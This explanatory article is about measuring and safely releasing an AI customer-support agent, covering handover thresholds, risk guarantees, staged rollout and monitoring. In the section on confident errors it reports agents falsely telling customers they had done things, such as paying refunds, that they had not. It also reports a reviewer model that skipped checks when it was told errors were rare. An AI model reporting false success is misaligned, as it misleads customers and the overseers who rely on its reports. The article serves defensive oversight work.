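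The method was tested on requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, to identify which would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. It matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs and outperformed importance sampling. This saving applies to separating risky requests from safe ones, and estimating an exact probability may need more runs. The method also depends on a second model that fails often and on a straight-line relationship that may not hold for other failures.

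Other methods borrow from physics, where researchers often need to simulate events that almost never happen. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses one to estimate how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The program repeatedly cuts off a story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep versions that are harder to read. It then reweights the results to reflect the model's normal behaviour.

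The conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports that 8 million generated texts were enough to study results with an estimated probability of one in 100 trillion. Ordinary sampling of a similar amount of text produced almost no extreme results. But some of the estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly their full value when the program ran twice as long, so they are probably reliable only to the nearest factor of ten.

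This approach needs only the model's output, but it works best when the failure can be measured on a scale. For example, a program can search for larger and larger refunds, but an invented returns policy is either present or absent. Dorman and colleagues note that such cases need a substitute measure that rises gradually as the model gets closer to the failure.

The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a second model nor altered probabilities. The program starts many replies at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones. It copies replies from groups that seem more likely to end in failure, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the replies' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however the program groups the replies,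 but poor grouping makes it less precise. To judge which replies are likely to fail, the program uses the model's internal activity, which a company that rents its model usually can't see.

All four methods hold the prompt fixed, so they could save the shop many of its 500 runs per email but couldn't reveal a rare email. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that varies the prompt instead and needs no access to the model's internals. The method breaks a rare failure into stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long reply is one in 1,000. At each stage, the program generates new prompts near the worst ones so far.

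Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how likely a model was to produce excessively long replies. The models they tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the prompts were strings of word fragments that a program assembled from random numbers, so they present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often customers would see the failure. To estimate that, the shop would need a generator that produces emails in the same proportions as its customers send them, including kinds it has not yet received.

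## Handing unfamiliar emails to a person

No forecast can cover a kind of email that the past set lacks, but the agent can hand emails that look unfamiliar or doubtful to a person. Software gives each email a doubt score, and a person takes over if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the agent acts. Statisticians call this selective prediction.

One possible score is the fraction of runs that differ from the most common decision when the agent handles the same email five times. With a threshold of 0.2, emails that score higher go to a person. For the blender with the cracked jug, all five runs grant the refund, so the score is 0 and the refund goes ahead. For the mixer that an aunt bought with a voucher, three runs offer an exchange and two refuse the return, so the score is 0.4 and the email goes to a person.

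### Signals of unfamiliarity and doubt

The most direct way to detect an unfamiliar email is to measure its distance from the nearest past email. This can mislead, because customers sometimes word an ordinary request oddly or make a new kind of request in familiar language. *SCOPE* (2026) separates these two cases in tests of requests outside a service's scope. Its method reads the model's internal activity at selected layers and rejects a request before the model writes a reply. This was more reliable than detectors that used only the model's final layer or its output. A company that rents its model usually can't read those layers and would have to measure distance with separate software.

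Even a perfect novelty signal would have caught none of the shop's 8 known errors, because all of them were on kinds of email with more than one example. The shop therefore also needs a signal of doubt.

Staff can also require the agent to name the rule behind each decision, and have ordinary code check that the rule exists. If the agent finds no rule, it hands the email to a person, as it would with the school's request to borrow four mixers. The check doesn't catch cases where the agent names a real rule that doesn't apply.

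A model's instructions affect how often it reports that nothing fits. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a test in which four models could reject documents that belonged to none of 16 categories. The same prompt, out of three, produced the most rejections from every model. But every document in the test deserved rejection, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The shop should therefore also count how often its agent reports no matching rule for emails that a rule clearly covers.

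Disagreement between repeated runs is a better-supported signal. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared several signals on open models using AUROC, the chance that a correct answer looks more reliable than a wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

| Signal | Factual questions | Multiple choice | Finding names in text | Extracting data records |
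|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between ten runs | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.67 | 0.65 to 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the model's words | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Lead of the likeliest word over the next | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.49 to 0.53 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.82 |

Agreement was the best signal on seven of the eight datasets. Combining signals raised the score by only 0.004 on average. These models were smaller than those most companies now use, and none worked as an agent with tools, so the shop should measure agreement on its own emails.

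The model's own confidence is easy to collect but predicts its errors poorly. In Kotte's tests, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% across datasets, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the tasks they got wrong most often.

Fixed rules send certain emails to a person regardless of how confident the agent is. The shop might hand over every refund above $100, every email that mentions an injury, and every request to speak to a person. In T-Tech's evaluation, Stoianov and colleagues count an ignored request for a handover as a failure to meet the customer's need.

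### Setting the threshold from 400 emails

Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that the agent is wrong on fewer than 1% of the emails it answers, counting every email it decides without a person as answered. The agent must then answer at least 299 of the checked emails without an error, by the zero-failure formula. A single error would raise the requirement to 473, more than the shop has. So the threshold must let the agent answer at least 299 of the 400 checked emails, about three quarters, and all 8 errors must be among the 101 or fewer that go to a person.

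For the shop to have an even chance of catching all eight errors, each one would need about a 92% chance of landing in the most doubtful quarter. If scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, a signal with an AUROC of 0.82, the best average for agreement in Kotte's tests, would catch all eight only about 7% of the time.

With a perfect signal, the agent could hand over far fewer emails. Kotte gives a formula for the smallest share that any method must hand over, where e is the agent's overall error rate and a is the target:

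(e − a)/(1 − a)

At an error rate of 2% and a target of 1%, this is about 1% of the mail, or 30 emails a month. The rest of the quarter is handed over because the signal is imperfect and the set of past emails is small. Checking more emails would help because the agent could then make a few errors and still pass, for example 12 in 2,000 answered emails.

The target error rate matters just as much. T-Tech aims for critical errors in fewer than 5% of the conversation segments that people review. If the shop set a 5% limit on ordinary errors, its agent would pass without handing any emails to a person, since 8 errors in 400 give an upper bound of 3.6% on the error rate.

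Staff will want to try several thresholds on the same 400 emails, and each one they try is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. Kotte corrects for this by having staff list the thresholds from strictest to most lenient before they look at any errors. They test the thresholds in that order at 95% confidence, stop at the first failure and use the last one that passed. They can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above 1% only if the first such threshold on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list is.

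For example, staff could use doubt scores from the 9,000 archived emails to find thresholds that let through about 75%, 80% and 85% of the mail, without needing any checked decisions. On the 400 emails, the 75% threshold lets through 302 with no errors, so it passes. The 80% threshold lets through 321 with one error, so it fails and the test ends. The shop uses the 75% threshold and hands over about a quarter of its mail. The shop was slightly lucky, because a threshold set at 75% has about a 43% chance of letting through fewer than 299 of the 400, which would be too few to pass.

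This procedure covers only one signal. If staff try several signals and keep the best, they also have to divide the 5% by the number of signals. With two signals, each would need 368 error-free emails. With three, each would need 408, more than the 400 available. The shop should therefore choose its signal using other emails, such as the archived ones where the agent and staff disagreed, and save the 400 for setting the threshold.

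### What the guarantee promises

The procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold at which the agent's true error rate on answered emails is above 1%. This guarantee holds only if the 400 emails are independent random draws from the shop's mail, and if the agent, the signal and the list of thresholds were all fixed before staff looked at the errors.

Kotte calls this conformal risk control, but the term often refers to a weaker promise about expected risk. *CORA* (2026), for instance, uses conformal risk control to limit harmful actions by an agent that operates mobile apps. For a support agent, the usual calculation counts the emails in the past set that the agent would answer wrongly, adds one for the email still to come, and chooses the most lenient threshold that satisfies

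(wrong answers + 1)/(400 + 1) ≤ 1%

The shop could then let 3 of the 8 errors through, because 4/401 is just under 1%. It would probably hand over fewer emails than under the stricter guarantee. But the shop would know only that the next email has at most a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer from the agent, averaged over all the past sets it might have drawn. Its actual past set may have produced a threshold that is too lenient. The 1% is also a share of all emails, including those the agent hands over, while the stricter guarantee covers only the emails the agent answers.

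### Why neither guarantee holds for novel mail

Both guarantees are averages over mail like the past set, so a low error rate on common emails can offset a high one on novel emails. Suppose the agent hands over half of the 180 novel emails in a normal month and gets 10% of the other 90 wrong. It also answers 2,160 familiar emails and gets 0.5% of them wrong. That makes about 20 errors in 2,250 answers, or 0.9%. The shop has met its 1% limit, although the error rate on novel emails is ten times that.

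The average error rate itself changes with the mix of emails. In the month of the coffee machine launch, 580 of the shop's 3,600 emails are novel. With the same signal and error rates, the agent answers 290 of them and gets 29 wrong. Its overall error rate on answered emails rises to 1.6%, well above the certified limit. The result would be worse if nobody had written the rules for the coffee machine yet.

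Kotte's experiments show the same contrast. When thresholds were set and tested on data from the same dataset, none of the 80 certified by the most successful method missed its target. When they were set on one dataset and tested on another, 14 of 16 missed. Those transfers were severe, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new items and would have had to decline at least a third of them to meet the 10% error target.

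Adjusting the threshold as results come in helps with slower changes. In a test with data ordered by date or source, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases and an adaptive method missed it in one. On the 16 severe transfers, the adaptive method did no better than fixed thresholds. A stricter monitor met the target on all 16 by declining to answer whenever it couldn't certify the error rate. That monitor received the right answer for every item, including those the model had declined.

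The shop gets only part of this feedback. Staff decide how to handle the emails the agent passes to them, so they can see which of those it would have got wrong. But the guarantee covers the emails the agent answers, and nobody learns the right decision on those unless someone checks them.

### Confident errors and fixed limits

Unknown unknowns, the emails an agent gets wrong while confident, receive low doubt scores, so they are not handed to a person. A stricter threshold first catches the errors with high doubt scores, so confident mistakes make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

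Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the successor to *τ-bench*. Agents built on eight families of models failed in 1,730 of them. In 36% of the failures, the agent told the customer it had done something it hadn't, such as paying a refund. In another 44%, it admitted that it couldn't finish, passed the customer to a person, or was still asking for permission. The rest were unclear.

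These false reports of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. The simulated customer in telecom could check the result independently, which may explain the difference, though Advani had only one such set of tasks. Models designed to reason at length were not safer, and one of them, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, falsely reported success in 79% of its failures, the highest share of any model.

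Using a second language model to decide when to doubt the agent isn't reliable either. Advani asked five models whether agents had completed their tasks and how sure they were, using several sets of instructions. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. They treated confident closing messages as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier based on words and phrases reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. But it was trained on hundreds of labelled false successes, and the shop has no serious errors to train one on.

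The shop can catch this error without a score. Before a reply goes out, ordinary code can check whether the payment log contains the refund the reply mentions.

Fixed limits on actions cap losses even when the agent is confidently wrong. Suppose the software lets the agent refund at most $100 per email and $1,000 per day without a person's approval. Even if every refund the agent makes on its own is a mistake, the loss can't exceed $1,000 a day. The daily limit is especially useful when one event affects many customers, because 80 wrong refunds of $50 would each pass the per-email limit but total $4,000.

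Refund limits don't restrict what the agent promises, but the shop could allow it to use only approved wording for refunds, deadlines and account rules, and have it hand any email that needs other wording to a person. That would prevent most invented policies, but staff would have to answer more emails.

### The cost of 750 handovers a month

If the agent hands over a quarter of 3,000 monthly emails, staff have 750 to answer. At five minutes each, these take about 63 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 3,000, so the agent still saves three quarters of the work. The supplier's pricing may also matter. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Zendesk, which sells support software, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes.

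Most of these handovers are unnecessary. At an error rate of 2%, the agent would get about 60 of the month's 3,000 emails wrong. Even if all 60 were among the 750 handed over, the agent would have got the other 690 right, and those customers wait longer for the same answer. The shop spends about an hour of staff time for each error it prevents, which is worthwhile if the error is a leaked address but too much if it is a slightly wrong delivery estimate.

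The threshold for handing an email to a person should depend on the cost of an error. A handover is worthwhile when the probability of an error multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of the handover. If five minutes of staff time costs $2.50 and a wrong refund costs $60, the agent should hand over a refund decision when the chance of an error is above about 4%. If a wrong delivery estimate costs the shop $5, the threshold is 50%.

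The shop can't estimate such probabilities well from 8 errors. It can't certify a separate threshold for refunds either, because the past set contains only 30 refund emails. A fixed refund limit is more practical, and the shop can use the doubt score to decide which other emails go to a person.

Staff can identify unnecessary handovers by recording what the agent would have done and comparing it with their own decision. Reliable results take a long time to collect. Even if the agent would have been right on all 20 handovers of the same kind, its error rate on that kind could still be as high as 14%. The shop might accept that for questions about opening hours, but not for refunds.

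Handovers also increase when staff are busiest. During the coffee machine launch, the agent would hand over half of the 580 novel emails and about 23% of the 3,020 familiar ones. That makes nearly 1,000 handovers, a third more than usual. If the shop loosened the threshold to clear the queue, the agent would answer more novel emails itself in the month when the guarantee is least reliable. The shop would do better to plan extra staff for launches and write one approved answer for each common new question.

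### What the person needs to see

A handover prevents an error only if the person decides better than the agent would have. For the mixer, a useful note might read, "The customer wants to return a mixer received as a present six weeks ago and wants an answer by Friday. The gift rule allows the return, but the voucher rule doesn't. The agent hasn't refunded or promised anything." The person also needs the customer's full email, the order and the text of both rules, in case the note leaves something out.

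When the agent hands an email to a person, its note should give the reason, because different reasons call for different work. If the agent found no rule for the email, someone may have to write one. If repeated runs gave different answers, the person should look for conflicting rules or a missing fact. If a refund is above the limit, the person may only need to check the amount quickly.

Software should fill in what has already happened from the logs rather than from the agent's account, because an agent can report a success that didn't occur, as in the cases Advani describes. If the agent writes that it has paid a refund when it hasn't, the person may close the case and leave the customer without the money.

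It is less clear whether the note should include the agent's proposed decision. A proposal saves typing when it is right, but it can sway the person's judgment. The shop could show the evidence first and reveal the proposal after the person has chosen what to do. With this handoff, people see only the emails on which the agent held back, instead of approving every reply.

### California's rule on reaching a person

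From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1609, signed on 28 September 2026, will require some companies to let customers reach a person. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that serve customers living in California. During business hours, they must offer a simple way to ask for a person, then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day.

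The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail. The kitchen shop is also far too small for the law to cover it. A large retailer with both an email agent and a chat window would need to meet the limit in chat, so its staff might have to leave the email queue to answer chats.

Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers can't sue under the law themselves.

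Another part of the law has no exception for email. A large business may not present a customer-service chatbot as a human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable customer is likely to be misled. The law defines chatbots broadly, so the rule probably covers email agents. A large company whose agent signed its emails "Sam", as Cursor's did, would probably have to tell customers that Sam was an AI.

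## Releasing the agent in stages and checking it afterwards

Staff set the handover threshold using 400 old emails, but the agent now has to handle next month's mail. Companies usually give an agent authority gradually and take it back if something goes wrong. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant released this way. The assistant first processed real requests while the previous system answered them. It then answered a small share of the traffic, with an immediate fallback, before the team extended it by region and language. The old system stayed available throughout.

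### Five stages of release

The table shows five stages the shop could use, with conditions it might set in advance for moving on and for stopping.

| Stage | What can reach customers | What the shop can learn | Move on when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing | Errors on current mail, failed record lookups | 400 random decisions contain no serious error | The agent sends a message or changes a record |
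| Drafts approved by staff | Errors that staff overlook | What staff correct, how customers respond | A month of drafts contains no serious error | Staff send a draft with a serious error |
| Automatic answers to a few low-risk kinds | Wrong answers to simple questions | How the agent does when nobody reads its replies first | Checks show an error rate below 1% | Any serious error |
| Limited release | Errors on any kind of email, for 5% of customers | Common faults | Two months pass without a stop | Any serious error, or too many ordinary ones |
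| Full release | Errors on all the mail the agent answers | Rare faults | | The same as for limited release |

In shadow mode, staff answer all the mail while the agent records what it would have done. The agent works with current records and rules, so staff don't have to reconstruct them as they would for a replay. In a month it would see about 180 novel emails. Like a replay, shadow mode can't show how customers would react to the agent's replies. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that manage computer services, lists questions to answer before giving an agent more authority, including which tool calls change something, how the agent expresses doubt, and what triggers a return to the earlier setup.

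When staff approve drafts, they check 3,000 decisions a month as part of their normal work. If they found no serious errors in a month, the upper bound on the serious-error rate would be about 0.1%, assuming they would have noticed any.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system at T-Tech that used drafts. The company first logged how staff worked, then had a model suggest each step, and finally let the model carry out the steps for which its confidence was highest. Staff accepted 87% of suggested clicks but only 51% of suggested messages. From a sample of 9,370 rejections, the team estimated that 37% reflected personal preference or an optional step. The shop should therefore ask staff to mark whether they changed a draft because it was wrong or because they preferred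 different wording.

The T-Tech system eventually completed 45% of sessions without staff, and the quality of its resolutions showed no significant change. If a safety check fails for one type of request, that type goes back to staff approval while the others stay automatic.

The shop could start by automating answers about parcel tracking and opening hours. The main risk is sorting an email into the wrong kind. "Where's my parcel? I've moved out and the new tenant says it came" looks like a tracking question, but it needs a person. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports that LinkedIn started with new workflows that had little traffic. Low traffic limits the damage, but it also means evidence arrives slowly. If the shop gets 30 emails of one kind a month, it would need ten months to collect the 299 error-free answers that show an error rate below 1%.

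### How carefully people check drafts

If the agent drafts all 3,000 replies and 2% are wrong, staff see one wrong draft in every 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and acted on its bad advice. The size of the effect appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

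Doctors seem to check drafts fairly carefully. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a live study of 10,679 replies, in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. But many of these drafts needed changes, which gave the doctors a reason to read closely. Staff may stop reading closely if their drafts are nearly always right.

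*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites studies of software development which found that many AI-written code changes received no review. When people did review AI-written code, the studies found, they went through 11.8% more rounds than for human-written code.

Showing the evidence beside the draft probably helps reviewers check it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases about unpaid debts, with and without an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents. With the assistant, they worked faster and made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three of the legal requirements. The shop could show the return rule and the delivery date next to each draft, so that a reviewer can check them in seconds.

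A second language model used as the reviewer might check nothing if it is told that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had one model check financial figures drafted by another, and varied the error rate the reviewer was told to expect. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and the switch came near the point where checking stopped being worth its stated cost.

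None of these studies measured how often people miss an error in drafts that are right 98% of the time. The shop can measure this itself by planting wrong drafts that the software won't send. If staff catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is 75%, with a plausible range of 60% to 86%. At that rate, about 15 of the 60 wrong drafts the agent writes each month would reach customers, with a plausible range of 8 to 24. Planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, because staff would catch obvious errors more often.

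### What 150 emails a month can reveal

At 5% of traffic, the agent sees 150 emails a month. The chance that a failure occurring once in 1,000 emails appears at least once is

1 − 0.999^150 = 14%

The table gives the same calculation for other rates and other shares of the mail.

| Share of mail | Emails a month | Failure once in 100 | Failure once in 1,000 | Failure once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
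| 5% | 150 | 78% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 25% | 750 | More than 99% | 53% | 7% |
| 100% | 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |

The shop would have to stay at 5% for 20 months to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 failure. Someone would also have to recognise it as a failure.

Common advice on release size assumes much more traffic than the shop has. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues start each new version at 1% to 5%. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a changed version for 24 to 48 hours. At the shop, a changed version would handle only 10 to 20 emails in two days at that level. An agent that gets one email in 20 wrong has a 60% chance of handling ten without an error.

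A limited release is still worthwhile because it finds common faults and reduces the damage from others. In the earlier example of 80 wrong refunds of $50, a release to 5% of customers would cut the loss from $4,000 to about $200. The shop should randomly assign customers rather than individual emails, so that the same process handles a customer's follow-up messages.

### Containing rare faults and stopping the release

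Many rare faults will first appear after full release, so the shop has to limit the damage they do. The refund limits from the handover stage cap the cost of each day's mistakes. The shop can also make actions easier to reverse, for example by holding refunds until the next morning so that staff can cancel a bad batch. Replies are harder to take back. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) points out that restoring an earlier configuration doesn't undo what the agent has already done outside the system. For agents that change records, Lonkar suggests that shadow mode or approval by a person may be more suitable than a live trial.

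Finding a fault quickly limits how many customers it affects. If a new fault produces 20 wrong replies a day, finding it after a day leaves 20 customers to contact, compared with 140 after a week. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends automatically returning to the previous version when triggered by, for example, signs of a data leak or an unusual pattern of tool calls. The shop could pause refunds if the agent, which normally issues about three a day, has issued 12 by noon. During the limited release, the shop could also allow automatic replies only in office hours, when someone is there to respond.

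Lonkar requires a limited release to have an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. At the shop, anyone on the support team should be able to turn the agent off without asking permission. Turning it off sends all mail to the staff queue. Only the support manager should be able to turn it back on, after reading the emails that caused the stop. Staff should practise this procedure before the release and time it. They should leave the agent's instructions unchanged during the limited release, or the results would come from two different agents.

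### Why looking every day causes false alarms

One serious error is enough to stop the release, but ordinary errors need a statistical rule. A standard test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone checks the results once, after a preset number of emails. Checking every day and stopping at the first alarming result makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one.

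*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which the factors under study had no effect. The standard test, run after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500, reported a false effect in about 35% of simulations. A sequential test, which accounts for repeated testing, did so in less than 5%.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015) brought sequential tests to online experiments, so that users could stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built these tests into a commercial product. Netflix uses them to stop faulty software releases automatically, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) covers counts of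 events such as errors.

The shop can use a simple version. The shop expects the agent to get fewer than 1% of its own answers wrong, which was the target for the handover threshold. The agent hands over about a quarter of the 150 emails a month and answers the other 112 or so. Staff check every answer and keep a score that starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the score by 5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the score reaches 20, staff stop the release.

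These multipliers compare an agent that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time. A wrong answer is five times as likely from the first agent, and a right answer is slightly less likely. If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

so the score has no tendency to rise. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, such a score has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often staff look at it. An agent with a lower error rate has an even smaller chance of a false alarm.

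The release stops if the agent makes two errors in its first 7 answers, three in its first 47, four in its first 87 or five in its first 127. An agent with a true error rate of 5% would be stopped after about 90 answers on average, or three and a half weeks.

A long run of right answers pushes the score far below 1, so the rule takes longer to trigger a stop if the agent gets worse later. Staff can reset the score to 1 each month, but every reset allows another 5% chance of a false alarm. Wrong answers to several emails about one incident can also trigger a stop even if the agent's usual error rate is below 1%, but the shop would want to stop in that case anyway.

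Testing one new version after another causes a similar problem, since a bad version will eventually pass by luck. Lonkar sets a total allowed chance of passing a bad version and divides it among successive versions, giving each a smaller share than the last and testing each on fresh data. With a total of 5%, the first version gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. To show an error rate below 1%, these versions would need 348, 486 and 567 error-free emails respectively, compared with 299 for a single test using the full 5%.

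### T-Tech's release of a referral agent

In November 2026, Stoianov and colleagues published a detailed account of how T-Tech released a support agent, from the first audit of old replies to five weeks of full use. The agent answers questions about bonuses for inviting friends to the company's services. It can look up customer records but can't change them. It replaced a bot that followed hand-written dialogue trees.

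The team began by checking old operator replies against the documents and records the agent would have. Over several rounds, editors and developers filled many of the gaps in that material. The last round covered 2,760 replies containing 8,680 factual claims. About 2,190 of those claims still lacked full support. Roughly half of these depended on missing or incomplete customer records, and the rest needed a document that didn't exist or an unwritten servicing rule.

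The team next ran an offline test on 500 random conversations that the old bot had passed to staff. An automated grader flagged answers that made unsupported claims, contradicted the evidence or broke a rule. The team then ran a nine-day trial with 19,118 customers, randomly divided among the old bot and four candidates. Professional assessors reviewed 800 conversations for each of the three candidates that T-Tech itself had trained.

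| Version | Answers flagged offline | Live conversations closed without staff | Critical errors in live review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | | 63.3% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 85.2% | |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Rewarded partly for writing like staff | 23.5% | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Final version | 8.6% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

Neither offline test could replace the live trial. In the first, a grader calibrated against human judgments compared how well replies matched the company's model answers. It favoured the version rewarded for style over the final version in 74.2% of comparisons that weren't ties, but with real customers the style-rewarded version closed fewer conversations and made more critical errors. The second test, which checked for unsupported claims, favoured the final version. But it also rated GPT-5.5 much worse than the final version, even though GPT-5.5 closed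 slightly more conversations.

T-Tech then compared the final version with the old bot in an eight-day randomised test, with about 17,600 conversations in each group. The share of conversations closed without staff rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, a gain of 17.5 percentage points (95% interval 16.4 to 18.8). Staff time per customer fell by 30.4%. Closing a conversation doesn't necessarily mean the problem was solved, but fewer customers came back within 48 hours (28.9%, compared with 34.1%).

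Customers were no happier with the agent, however. They gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.38, compared with 4.45 for the old bot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Customers rated only about one conversation in ten. After full release, weekly averages of the daily ratings were between 4.08 and 4.10, about 0.3 points below the agent's rating in the test. Stoianov and colleagues describe these ratings as stable. By then there was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the agent, the mix of requests or something else caused the drop.

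The expert review found critical errors in about five of 722 conversation segments from the agent's group, or 0.7%. The 95% interval was 0.3% to 1.6%, well below T-Tech's limit of 5%. Assessors didn't know which version they were reading, and an error counted only if at least three of five agreed on it. This is good evidence that the agent met the limit, but the limit is loose. If segments are roughly equivalent to conversations, even the rates in that interval would mean about 50 to 280 conversations with a critical error during the eight days.

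The result also can't show how safely the agent would handle refunds, since it had no tool for issuing them. The kitchen shop can learn more from the order of the tests than from the error rate.

### Random review, targeted review and permanent tests

After full release, the shop's agent answers about 2,250 emails a month. Staff could check a random 100 of them each month in a little over three hours. If they found no serious errors in a year, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.25%. T-Tech also kept reviewing conversations, and found errors of some kind in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations (12.07%). Most would not have counted as critical, and the figure isn't directly comparable with the 9.3% found in the randomised test because the samples differ.

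Random review finds rare faults slowly. If the agent makes the same serious error three times a month, a random sample of 100 of that month's 2,250 answers has about a 13% chance of including at least one of them. On average, the error would occur more than 20 times before a reviewer saw it. Staff therefore also need a targeted review of complaints, large refunds and replies that an automated grader flags. They should keep the two sets of results separate or weight them as described earlier.

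Reviewers also need to see exactly what the customer saw. At T-Tech, the review software corrupted currency symbols that had been correct in the agent's replies. Reviewers reported the corrupted symbols as errors in 139 of 1,025 answers used to check an automated grader.

Each confirmed error should become a permanent test. Staff should save the email, the customer's records, the date and the right decision, and rerun the case before releasing any change to the agent. They should add a few variations, since a repair may work only for the original wording. When a rule changes, they should update the tests that depend on it. These tests show whether old repairs still work but, like the invented emails, they can't be used to estimate the error rate.

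New kinds of email should be monitored separately. The shop expects about six novel emails a day, and the agent can report each email for which it finds no matching rule. If novel emails arrived independently, 15 or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in two years, so a count that high probably means something has happened. A smaller warning sign is several customers describing the same unfamiliar problem within a few hours. An alert for this might have brought the logout emails to a person at Cursor sooner, although the first customer would still have received the invented rule.

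### CARE at a food-delivery service

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous checking at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by Meituan. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 in its support agent with a smaller model of its own, and to use that model's mistakes to keep improving it.

A separate language model continuously inspects the agent's conversations. It scores how suspicious each one looks, then examines samples from three groups: the most suspicious conversations, which contain the most errors; borderline ones, which show where the scoring is uncertain; and low-scoring or rare ones, which may reveal new types of failure. An independent reviewer challenges each finding, and neither reviewer is told which version of the agent wrote the reply. If they can't confirm an error, the case stays undecided.

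For each confirmed failure, the system looks for the cause by replaying the conversation with a different model, set of instructions or tool. Staff repair faulty instructions and tools, while failures caused by the model become training material. Before a new version goes live, it must score at least as well overall as the current one in offline tests, do well enough in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and get a person's approval. The previous version stays available as a fallback.

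The offline tests use 559 simulated cases based on the latest company rules, none of which were used for training. After five rounds, the share of these conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The share of cases the agent handled successfully rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, still below GPT-5.4's 96.8%.

Live results were less steady. The first retrained version did better than its predecessor on both offline measures, but the share of customers who gave it four or five stars was 8.0 percentage points below GPT-5.4's, compared with 4.6 points below for its predecessor. By the last two rounds, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Changes in the surrounding software and the mix of customers may explain part of this pattern, and few customers left ratings in the early periods.

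One experimental version shows why Keeta uses more than one measure. It handed conversations to a person in the first turn, so it had few chances to make a mistake. Only 1.88% of its conversations had a confirmed fault, slightly fewer than in the version Keeta released, but it handled just 15.1% of the simulated cases successfully.

### Repeating the stages after a change

An agent can get worse without anyone at the company editing it. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists new versions from the model's supplier and updated documents among the causes. The shop should record which model, instructions and documents produced each reply, and ask its supplier for a fixed model version if one is available. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* says a team should withdraw the agent's permission to act when conditions change materially,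 and return it to shadow mode until it has passed the tests again.

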